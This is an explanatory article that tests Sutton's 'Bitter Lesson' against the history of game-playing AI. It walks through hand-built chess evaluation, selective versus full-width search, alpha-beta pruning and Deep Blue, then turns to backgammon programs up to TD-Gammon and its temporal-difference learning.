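# Historical cases where general learning and search overtook hand-built knowledge in AI

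## Sutton's claim and the concepts needed to test it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have had two broad ways of making a program good at a task. They can build in knowledge by hand, by studying the task or asking people who are good at it and writing what they find into the program as facts, rules or numerical weights. Or they can write a more general procedure and leave the rest to computation. That procedure may be search, in which the program generates and compares many possibilities before choosing one, or learning, in which it sets its parameters automatically from data or experience. In game playing, speech recognition, computer vision and language processing, researchers relied on hand-built knowledge for years or decades before programs that used search, learning or both overtook theirs.

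The best-known statement of this pattern is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a web essay of about a thousand words. Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power win in the end, by a large margin. He is a professor at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes him as a contrarian in his own field.

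Sutton's observation has four parts:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning.

Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but he thinks they do in practice. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, they become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

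Sutton's essay rests on four cases. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997. In Go, search and learning from self-play succeeded about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods (hidden Markov models) beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-designed features. Backgammon, machine translation and language analysis also belong here because they test the same claim. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton named a backgammon program as the forerunner of the Go program AlphaGo. He also asserts in the essay, without detail, that statistical methods spread from speech recognition to all of language processing.

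*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, published in ICLR Blogposts, distinguishes "soft" and "hard" readings of the essay. The soft reading is that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods built on computation. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Historical cases can test only the soft reading, which is also closer to Sutton's later description of the lesson. He told Patel that it is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years.

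### A chess position scored by hand

Deciding who stands better in a chess position is a small problem that introduces the technical ideas behind the claim. Suppose White has a rook, Black has a bishop and two pawns, and the two sides are otherwise equal.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave the classic recipe. Take the values that beginners learn (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), add them up for each side, and subtract Black's total from White's:

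score = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′)

The plain letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters count Black's. In the example the score is 5 − 3 − 2 = 0, so the position is level. Each difference in the formula is a *feature*, a measured property of the input that the program uses to make its decision. The whole formula is an *evaluation function*, which scores a position without playing it out. Shannon's full version also subtracted half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. A person chose both the features and their weights, and Shannon said the half and the tenth were his own rough estimates.

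Such a formula fails badly in the middle of an exchange. If material is level and White's queen takes a pawn that another pawn defends, the score is +1 immediately after the capture but −8 once Black takes the queen. Shannon's remedy was search, in which the program lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth, and applies the evaluation function only to the positions at the end. It then works backwards, assuming that Black always picks the reply with the lowest score and White the move with the highest. Taking the pawn now scores −8, so the program doesn't take it.

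Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, two moves by each side give roughly a million, and a whole game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. No computer can search that many, so a chess program needs an evaluation function. Better evaluation can make up for shallower search, and vice versa.

### The same values, fitted to results

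Instead of writing the piece values down, one can work them out from games. In *learning from labelled examples*, the program receives many inputs together with the right answer for each, and adjusts its weights until its own answers come close. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) contains a clean instance. AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, and the researchers had 10,000 of its fast games against itself. They labelled positions from these games with the final result *z*: 1 if the side to move went on to win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Their simplified evaluation function used nothing but the differences in piece counts, *d*, and a weight *w* for each, plus a constant:

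prediction *g* = tanh(*w* · *d*)

The dot stands for multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the products, and tanh maps the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers chose the weights that minimized the average of (*z* − *g*)², without building in the rule that a rook is worth about five pawns. They then divided each weight by the pawn's, which gave 3.05 for the knight, 3.33 for the bishop, 5.63 for the rook and 9.5 for the queen.

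*Gradient descent* is the standard way of finding such weights. It starts from arbitrary values, measures the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. For the formula above, each weight changes by 2 × step size × (*z* − *g*) × (1 − *g*²) × *d*. Suppose every piece starts with a weight of 1. The example position then has a weighted sum of 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, and the prediction is −0.96, an almost certain win for Black. If White won, a step size of 0.1 raises the rook's weight to about 1.028 and lowers the bishop's to about 0.972. The pawn's weight drops twice as far, to about 0.944, because the sides differ by two pawns. One game is poor evidence, since White may have won for reasons unrelated to material. Over thousands of positions, such effects tend to cancel out.

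*Learning from self-play* removes the need for a stock of finished games. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, a thesis on game programs, describes an experiment in which all five piece values began at 1 and the program played 10,000 games against itself. It looked four half-moves ahead and chose at random between moves it scored equally. After each game, it adjusted the values to move its earlier predictions of the result towards its later ones. Within a few hundred games, the values ranked the pieces in the right order. Search was part of the learning, since 10,000 games with randomly chosen moves produced no useful values.

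| Origin of the values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Rook against bishop and two pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand (Shannon) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Fitted to labelled positions (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*) | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 | +0.30 |
| Learned from self-play, average of five runs (*Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*) | 1 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 | −0.41 |

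The example slightly favors White under one learned set of values and Black under the other. Learned values reflect the games they came from, and AlphaZero plays very different chess from a program that searches four half-moves ahead and counts only material.

A *neural network* extends this idea. The formula with tanh multiplies, adds and squeezes once, while a network does this many times in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. The input can be the bare board (which piece stands on which square) instead of a list of piece counts, and the early layers can then develop features that no person chose. AlphaZero's real evaluation function is a deep network of this type. It also ends in a tanh, and its training minimises the same squared error, among other things.

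Testing whether learned values are better than handwritten ones requires a *benchmark*, a shared test that scores different systems in the same way. The thesis used a small one, in which two copies of the same program played matches of 2,000 games, one with the learned values and the other with 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. The learned values scored 58 or 59 per cent in each of five matches. That result holds for programs that count only material, and according to the thesis, other features might change the best values. In speech, vision or translation, the benchmark is usually a fixed set of recordings, pictures or sentences with known answers. The *crossover* is the point at which a learned or search-based system first beats the best engineered one on such a test.

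### Cheaper computation

Search and learning both produce better results when given more computing power, while hand-coded knowledge, such as the chess piece values 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1, does not improve on a faster machine. The price of computing power therefore matters to Sutton's claim. A team that plans around the computer it has today can improve its program mainly by adding knowledge, but Sutton argues that massively more computation becomes available over a slightly longer time than a typical research project. A 2019 estimate by the group AI Impacts, cited by the research institute Epoch AI, has the computing power per dollar of ordinary processors doubling every 2.32 years, or growing tenfold in 7.7. For AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI puts the doubling time at 1.7 years. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that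 ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo rating points in chess, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 80 per cent. On these figures, a team with a fixed budget and an unchanged program would gain around 31 points a year just by replacing its computers. This is a rough estimate, because the 242 points come from a correlation across programs whose algorithms were improving too. The yearly gain also depends on exponential growth in computing power, since every extra move of look-ahead multiplies the work. Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power behind chess programs rose by a factor of about 10^8.

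### Hand-built, learned and hybrid systems

Shannon's formula has hand-built features and weights, while a system at the other extreme learns both from data. Much of the history lies in between, in *hybrid systems*, which combine hand-built knowledge with learning or large-scale search. The program in the self-play experiment is an example. It learned five numbers, but people wrote its search and decided that it should score positions by counting pieces, though *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* counts the rules of chess as the only chess-specific knowledge it received.

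Hybrids could still be strong. The chess program KnightCap used hand-chosen features, and its developers, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, set every weight to zero except the piece values. The program then learned the remaining weights by playing opponents on the internet, and its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games. For the board game Othello, *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* also used hand-chosen features and fitted their weights to a large number of labelled positions.

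Training data is hard to classify because people often produced it. A translation program that learns from human translations depends on human skill, though no one wrote rules of translation into it. Here, hand-built knowledge means only what people put into a program because they understood the task, so such data does not count. That boundary is open to dispute. Sutton himself told Patel that large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

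### What each case has to answer

To test the four-part observation against a field's history, we need to know four things: what the researchers engineered, how well it worked while it was the best available, what replaced it, and whether search, learning or something else made the difference. Without the first two, we cannot tell whether the hand-built knowledge helped at first or whether progress later levelled off.

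It also matters what hand-built knowledge the winning method kept. Sutton writes that vision researchers have discarded their old features, but that modern networks still use convolution (applying the same small filter at every position in an image) and "certain kinds of invariances". People built these into the networks because they understood something about images.

The last concept is how long the change took. Sutton says that the breakthrough arrives "eventually" but gives no time limit, so a field in which engineered methods still lead could always be counted as one where the breakthrough has not happened yet. Dates make the claim easier to check and show whether a researcher who chose the engineered method would have seen it overtaken after three years or thirty.

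## How deep search beat selective play in chess

A chess program with an evaluation function must still choose which moves to examine. Shannon described two strategies in his 1950 paper. A *type A* program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. A *type B* program examines only promising moves, and follows checks and captures until the position is quiet. He favored type B because three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions. Even at a millionth of a second per position, which he called very optimistic, a type A program would need more than 16 minutes per move to look just three moves ahead. People examine far fewer positions; in an experiment that Shannon cited, a chess master looked at 16 variations containing 44 positions in all.

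Type B programs examine only selected moves, so someone has to write down what makes a move worth examining. Shannon proposed high marks for checks, captures and attacking moves, medium marks for defensive moves and low marks for most others. He warned against screening out moves that only look bad at first, such as leaving a piece open to capture, because they are often very strong. Most early programmers still chose type B.

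### Programs that selected their moves

Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, was the best chess program of the 1960s. According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, it considered 15 moves at each of the first two half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side) and 9 at each of the next two. A search five half-moves deep covered 127,575 moves. A full search to that depth would have covered 52.5 million, assuming 35 legal moves per position, a common estimate of the average. Mac Hack entered a human tournament in January 1967. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, judged it superior to all earlier programs and to most casual players.

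Selective programs saved work by examining fewer moves, but they sometimes discarded good ones. Suppose a selection rule keeps the key move 95 times out of 100. If its errors are independent, a line of play that depends on five such choices survives only 77 per cent of the time, and a longer line survives less often. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, blame the early programs' poor play on this neglect of good moves.

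The students David Slate, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen wrote Northwestern University's program Chess. Its early versions were type B programs and won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. A crude evaluation function both scored the final positions and picked the "best-n" moves to explore earlier in the tree. In passages reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin put version 3.6 at a low amateur level and expected its luck to end in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders". The code was so tangled that they had trouble finding the evaluation function in it.

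Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, made the most ambitious attempt to program a master's way of thinking. His program, Pioneer, was supposed to trace the paths by which pieces could reach their targets and search only the moves that served a plan. The computer scientist Hans Berliner, also a very strong player, called Botvinnik's 1970 book about it magnificent and used parts of the idea in his own programs. But in *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style*, Berliner wrote that he knew of no published game by Pioneer after more than 20 years of work. He also found an oversight in an analysis that Botvinnik published in 1993. The program rated White's position as satisfactory at the end of one line, although Black could give a queen check that won a rook. A note in the journal attributed this to an error in the subroutine that detects forks.

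Berliner was a rival, and his article is scathing, but another account supports him on the lack of a visible program. According to the chess news site ChessBase, when Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, visited Botvinnik's team, its members explained their selective search at length but could not show him the computer or the program. Pioneer therefore never got far enough to lose tournament games because of missed moves.

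David Wilkins's PARADISE, from the late 1970s, was a more successful experiment of this type. It used many handwritten rules to recognise patterns and propose plans, then ran a small search to check the plans. It solved difficult tactical problems, but only in sharp middlegame positions, and it did not play whole games.

Berliner gave a reason to doubt that such programs could ever cover all of chess. In one of Botvinnik's endgame examples, he estimated that a program would need to be 20 pages long to judge the position correctly without search, whereas searching 20 more positions would probably have settled it. Chess contains many thousands of such situations. Berliner thought every plan needed a search "to act as devil's advocate", but he did not reject planning and was then working on a selective program of his own.

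### The switch to full width

Slate and Atkin rewrote their program from scratch in 1973. They had lost patience with its plausible-move generator and, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The new program, Chess 4.0, won the North American championship within months, with little testing. Later versions won the 1977 world computer championship. Across all its versions, the program won eight of the first ten North American titles.

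The titles alone don't prove that full width was better, since the selective versions had won titles too. The rewrite also gave the program a cleaner design, and the program later ran on faster computers. In 1974 Chess 4.0 lost to Chaos, a selective program. Better evidence came at the 1980 world championship, where Chaos tied for first with Belle, a machine with special chess circuits that Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Labs. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

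Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer chess champion, had also begun as a selective program. Its developers found that discarding moves often saved too little time to justify the risk. A faster computer let them search every move while keeping much of the chess knowledge that was slow to compute. Awit, a selective program from the University of Alberta, still tied for second place in a New York tournament in 1983.

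### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

Full-width search was affordable because a program can examine every *relevant* move without visiting every position. Suppose that White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, with the following scores from White's point of view:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
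| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +4 | −7 |
| C | +6 | −6 | 0 | −6 |

*Minimax* is the name for the backward reasoning in Shannon's search. Here it scores all nine positions and picks move A.

*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer with less work. The program first scores all three replies to A and finds that White can get +1. The first reply to B gives −7, so B is worth at most −7, which is worse than A, and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C doesn't rule it out, but the second gives −6, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine. If it had tried Black's best reply to C first, it would have scored five. In the order B, C, A, it would have scored all nine, because it would not have had A's score in time to skip any replies to B or C.

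Mac Hack's plausible-move generator discarded moves that scored poorly under a person's rules of thumb, so it could discard a good move. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk because it skips only lines of play that cannot change the result of the search.

For *W* moves per position and a depth of *D* half-moves, plain minimax scores *W*^*D* final positions. With ideal ordering, alpha-beta scores

*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1

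where the brackets round *D*/2 up and down. The small tree gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With 35 moves per position and six half-moves, 35^6 is 1,838,265,625, about 1.8 billion, while 35³ + 35³ − 1 is 85,749. That is about 21,000 times fewer, and it roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in the same time.

Programmers knew the basic idea of alpha-beta pruning by 1958, and the selective Chess 3.6 used it before Chess 4.0 did. In the 1970s, computers improved and programs got better at ordering moves. They tried captures first, since a capture often refutes a bad move, and they tried moves that had just refuted something elsewhere in the tree. They also searched one half-move deep, then two, then three, storing the best moves in a table to guide the next round. Early experimenters were surprised to find that these repeated searches often took less time in total than a single search straight to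 the final depth. Some of these rules draw on knowledge of chess, but ordering moves badly only slows the search, whereas a selective program that discards the right move can lose the game.

Full-width search can also go wrong because it stops at a maximum depth. Marsland gives a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay this by sacrificing pawns. A program that searches eight half-moves ahead may give up four pawns and count the queen as saved, because the loss now comes just after the eighth half-move. Programmers reduced this *horizon effect* with a *quiescence search*, which continues past the normal depth with captures and sometimes checks, so even "brute-force" programs searched some lines further than others. Hsu (1999), the designer of Deep Blue's chips, cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one that searched four half-moves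 deeper without it. Quiescence search usually examines only two to four times as many positions, whereas four more half-moves can require a thousand times as many.

### What another half-move is worth

Thompson measured the value of depth by playing versions of Belle against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises the results. In 1982, over depths of three to eight half-moves, each extra half-move added 246 Elo points on average. In 1983, Condon and Thompson played every version from four to nine half-moves against every other, and the average gain per half-move was 217 points.

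Most people expected the benefit of searching deeper to shrink quickly, so a nearly constant gain surprised them. It also meant that builders could improve a machine's play by making it faster. Later experiments seemed to support this. Hitech, a special-purpose machine from Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, gained 195 rating points for each extra half-move of search, and Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, gained 232.

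These figures are uncertain because each Belle match had only 20 games. By the formula Heinz uses, a 15–5 result is compatible with a true advantage anywhere from about 40 to nearly 480 points. He concluded that none of the earlier experiments could measure the differences reliably, so the gap between Hitech and Lotech is weak evidence too. Heinz then ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths of 5 to 12 half-moves. The deeper version won its matches throughout this range, but it won fewer games and drew more as depth increased, which suggests diminishing returns from extra depth.

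### Deep Blue

Belle earned a US master rating in 1983. In 1988 Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon by a team that included Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of the team then moved to IBM to build its successors. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, give the speed of each machine and the number of groups into which its evaluation features fell:

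| Machine | First played | Positions per second | Groups of evaluation features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000 to 2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4 to 7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 100 to 200 million | 38 |

The first version of Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, and the second beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. The second version had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chess chips, and each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. For a search of 12 half-moves, one processor handled the first four, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips did the last four. In searches of more than a minute during the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions per second. A three-minute search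 examined every move to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves.

At that speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. The formula for ideal alpha-beta gives only 3.7 billion final positions at 12 half-moves. Some of the difference comes from imperfect move ordering, and some from poor coordination of the parallel search, whose efficiency Campbell and colleagues put at only about 8 to 12 per cent. Some also comes from deliberately searching certain lines much further than others.

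The Deep Blue team wanted a "highly non-uniform" search. After Deep Thought lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who had clearly seen further ahead, they concluded that strong players calculate some lines more deeply than any uniform search could. Deep Blue therefore reduced its full-width search by about two half-moves so that it could extend some lines further. The program gave a line credit when one move was much better than all the alternatives, or when a player had only one legal move. Once a line had built up enough credit, the program searched it more deeply. Hsu reports that forcing lines reached about 40 half-moves. This selective search was safer than Mac Hack's because Deep Blue examined every move to a reasonable minimum depth, which its designers called insurance, and then added depth where it seemed useful.

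Deep Blue's evaluation function contained far more chess knowledge than Shannon's. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with a value, and people had created and tuned the large majority by hand. Shannon had suggested a bonus for a rook on an open file (a column without pawns). Deep Blue used a table with 192 entries for each side that accounted for enemy pawns on the file, whatever blocked or guarded it, the side's own pawns, the number of rooks and how central the file was. A special rule gave a rook about half the usual open-file value when the pawn in front of it could open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues call that feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

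Grandmasters supplied much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge. Joel Benjamin played test games against the machine, and the team added features to fix problems that appeared in those games and in the 1996 match. He also led the work on an opening book of about 4,000 positions, with help from three other grandmasters. In positions outside the book, Deep Blue gave bonuses to moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 games. It also had databases of endgames with five or fewer pieces. Some of this mattered little against Kasparov, because he avoided the lines prepared specially for him and the endgame databases played no critical role.

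Learning played a very small part. One automatic tool looked for features whose weights made little difference, so people could examine them. Another adjusted the weights for the pawns that shelter the king, and showed that the hand-tuned values had been systematically too low.

The strongest evidence against the label "brute force" is how the team spent its time between the two matches. The 1997 machine had more than twice as many chips, and each chip was faster. But the designers considered the search good enough and devoted "the vast majority" of their time to designing, testing and tuning the new evaluation function. They left the inefficient parallel search largely alone. Hsu writes that more software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but that the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead.

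His reason was that human opponents find gaps and exploit them. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master of comparable strength to Cray Blitz, beat the program 4–0 by exploiting typical computer weaknesses. In 1996 Kasparov was level with Deep Blue after four games, worked out where it was weak, and won the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu concluded. The new chip was to include as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible, with speed as the second priority.

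### How much of Sutton's account survives

Sutton is right about move selection. Hand-built selection was the obvious method on the computers of the 1960s, and it produced the best programs of its day. It later became a liability that its own developers wanted to drop, and full-width search replaced it as computers became faster. The change was fairly quick. Chess 4.0 came six years after Mac Hack's first tournament, and Belle beat Chaos seven years after that. When Marsland wrote that traditional AI techniques had failed at chess, he meant selection techniques.

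Deep search was also the main reason machines reached grandmaster level. In 1988, Deep Thought achieved a rating above 2650 over 25 games, with a far simpler evaluation function than Deep Blue's. Adding knowledge to Mac Hack had never brought it close to that rating.

Programs gained more hand-built knowledge for evaluating positions as they became faster, and the fastest machine had the most of it, so the success of deep search was not a defeat for hand-built knowledge in general. Knowledge probably worked better for evaluating positions than for discarding moves because evaluation errors were easier to correct. If an evaluation function misjudges a position, a deeper search may still expose the error, but no search can recover a move that the program has already discarded.

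Sutton's remark that knowledge and computation compete for researchers' time only partly fits Deep Blue. They did compete, and the team gave most of its time to knowledge in the last year before the victory, but the two worked together in the machine itself. Adding a feature to an ordinary chess program can slow the search too much. Deep Blue's special hardware sped up the search and also let the team use more knowledge without slowing it, because the chips evaluated a position in a fixed time however many of their features were in use. Even before Deep Blue, the builders of Deep Thought 2 had accepted a slower machine so that it could recognise bishops on opposite-colored squares, which often lead to a draw.

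Nobody can say how much of Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov came from search and how much from its evaluation function. The second version of the machine was faster than the first and had a new evaluation function, and it won the six-game match by one point. No one tested its search with a simple evaluation function, or its evaluation function with a shallow search, against an opponent like Kasparov. Campbell and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, attribute the result to no single factor and say that search capacity, non-uniform search and complex evaluation were all critical.

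By 1997 most chess programs had moved away from full-width search and were pruning again, with a method called the null move. The program lets one side pass and searches the result to a reduced depth. If that side's position is still good enough to refute the opponent's last move, the program assumes that a real move would refute it too, and skips the full search. This works because moving is almost always better than passing in chess, and it fails in the rare positions where every move does harm. The null move uses a search to decide what to prune, whereas Mac Hack had relied on a fixed ranking of plausible moves. Campbell and colleagues thought that pruning might have improved Deep Blue significantly.

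Marsland and Björnsson expected the next major improvements to come from more chess knowledge, because each additional half-move of search was adding less. Evaluation did have a lot of room for improvement, but the largest gains came much later, from the learned networks of AlphaZero and Stockfish.

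## Backgammon programs that learned by playing themselves

Deep search won at chess but was of little use in backgammon. Two players roll dice to move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker, called a blot, hits it and sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there.

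Two dice give 21 different rolls, and a player can usually play each roll in about 20 ways. That makes roughly 420 continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. A full search four half-moves deep reaches about 1.5 million final positions in chess and about 31 billion in backgammon. Alpha-beta pruning also helps less in backgammon, because a program has to average over the opponent's rolls, so a strong reply to one roll doesn't refute a move. Backgammon programs therefore depended on judging positions well with almost no search.

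### BKG, a hand-built evaluation function

Hans Berliner, the critic of Botvinnik's chess program, took up backgammon in 1974 because he wanted to study evaluation alone, and in chess it is hard to separate from search. *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon* (Berliner, 1977) describes the features he built. To judge the danger to blots, the program worked out how the opponent could best use every possible roll to hit. To judge blockades, it used a table that covered every pattern of up to seven blocking points in front of a checker and gave the number of rolls that would still let the checker move. Other tables gave the chance of taking the last few checkers off in a given number of rolls.

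Combining the features was harder. A sum with fixed weights gave each feature the same importance in every position. Berliner then sorted positions into classes with a separate formula for each, but the program played badly at the borders between classes. It delayed normal moves that led into a new class because they involved a temporary risk, or because the new formula gave little weight to an advantage that the old one had counted.

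*Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) reports a better solution. The new formula was *V* = *A*₁*F*₁ + *A*₂*F*₂ + … + *A*ₙ*F*ₙ, where each *F* measures features of the position and each *A* is a coefficient that changes slowly during the game, for example with its stage. BKG's score on problems from an intermediate textbook rose from 45 to 66 per cent. The new versions had only 15 to 20 per cent more backgammon knowledge, so Berliner credited the smoother formula with most of the gain.

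In July 1979, BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match. It was the first program to beat a reigning world champion at a recognised intellectual game. But Berliner himself concluded that Villa had played better and BKG had rolled better dice. He thought a good intermediate player would win such a short match against a world-class player about one time in three.

BKG took almost four person-years of work, and Berliner expected to keep improving it "by merely adding new knowledge". Yet Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, still called BKG probably the best program of any kind before his own. This fits Sutton's claim that progress from built-in knowledge levels off, but it could also mean that few people kept working on such programs.

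### Samuel's checkers program and Neurogammon

Learning an evaluation function from self-play was an old idea. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that adjusted the weights of its evaluation function by playing itself. Samuel had designed its features with help from checkers experts, and he found he also had to give it an intermediate goal, winning material. He was disappointed that he could not get the program to define its own features.

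Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, began by training neural networks to imitate experts, using recorded games. The resulting program, Neurogammon, took as input the number of checkers on each point and a few hand-made features that expressed important expert concepts. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that it won all five of its matches in London and became the first learning program to win a tournament. However, it was still only a strong intermediate player.

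### The temporal-difference update

Tesauro then stopped using expert games. When a program learns only from its own games, the result shows who won, but not which of the 50 or 60 positions the program misjudged. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning*, a method that Sutton published in 1988, addresses this by comparing successive predictions. If a network puts White's chances at 55 per cent and then at 65 per cent one half-move later, the first estimate was probably too low, and the program can correct it without waiting for the end of the game. The chess program that learned its piece values from self-play used the same idea.

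Tesauro used a version called TD(λ), which changes the network's weights after each half-move:

*w*[*t*+1] − *w*[*t*] = α (*Y*[*t*+1] − *Y*[*t*]) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ λ^(*t*−*k*) ∇*Y*[*k*]

- *w*[*t*] is the set of weights at step *t*.
- *Y*[*t*] is the network's prediction for the position at step *t*, such as White's chance of winning.
- α is the step size.
- ∇*Y*[*k*] is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the prediction for position *k*.
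- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly a correction applies to earlier positions.

At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of *Y*[*t*+1].

Suppose the predictions for the third and fourth positions are 0.55 and 0.65, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7, the values Tesauro used in his first experiments. If a weight has gradients of 0.2, 0 and 0.3 at the first three positions, their discounted sum is 0.7² × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.398. Multiplying this by α and by the 0.10 change in prediction gives the increase in the weight, 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.398, or about 0.004. The increase would be 0.003 with λ = 0, which counts only the third position, and 0.005 with λ = 1, which counts all three fully. The program adjusts thousands of weights this way after every half-move.

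During training, the network played both sides. It scored every position that the roll allowed and chose the best one for the side to move. Its weights were random at first, so the early games were random too. They often lasted hundreds or even thousands of half-moves, and Tesauro did not expect the training to work.

### What the network learned from the raw board

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro tested his networks against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program. He estimated that a human beginner would win about 40 per cent of games against Gammontool and an expert about 75 per cent.

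| Program | Learned from | Hand-made features | Wins against Gammontool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on expert choices | More than 15,000 expert positions | No | 59.4% |
| Neurogammon | Expert games | Yes | 65% |
| Self-taught network, 40 hidden units | 200,000 games against itself | No | 66.2% |
| Self-taught network, 80 hidden units | More than 300,000 games against itself | Yes | 73% |

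The first and third rows give the most direct comparison, because both networks received the same raw description of the board. The self-taught network also won 55 per cent of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one. The network had therefore learned more from self-play than it did from a large set of expert decisions. Over another 10,000 games, the self-taught network split the wins evenly with Neurogammon, which had hand-made features as well as expert training.

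The self-taught network also developed its own features, which Samuel had wanted but never achieved. One hidden unit responded mainly to who was ahead in the race, and another to the chances of a successful attack. Boyan (1992) independently implemented the method in a Cambridge thesis and confirmed Tesauro's results.

### How close TD-Gammon came to the best humans

Accounts of TD-Gammon as a program that reached the top from nothing merge the last two rows of the table. The raw-board network was a strong intermediate player. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, and every numbered version of TD-Gammon had them. These versions played three series against leading players:

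| Version | Games | Net points lost | Loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

The jump from 66 to 73 per cent does not measure the effect of the features alone, because the 80-unit network in the earlier table was also twice as large as the raw-board one and trained for longer. Version 2.0 had much more training than version 1.0 and added a search of two half-moves. Players may offer to double the stakes during a game, and TD-Gammon used a formula from the 1970s for these decisions. It was a hybrid system that relied mostly on learning.

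Forty games are too few to rank players in a game with so much luck, so the opinions of experts who studied TD-Gammon's moves are better evidence. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played the 40-game series, estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Its remaining faults were small errors in endgames and doubling. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and thought its positional judgement was far better than his own.

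TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For 30 years, almost all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, risking a hit for the chance to build a strong block. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon *rollout*, which plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. Using the 1 to separate the two rearmost checkers had a better average. A few top players did well with this move in tournaments, and by 1995 the old one had almost vanished from competition. A program trained to imitate the experts of the 1980s would have learned the worse move.

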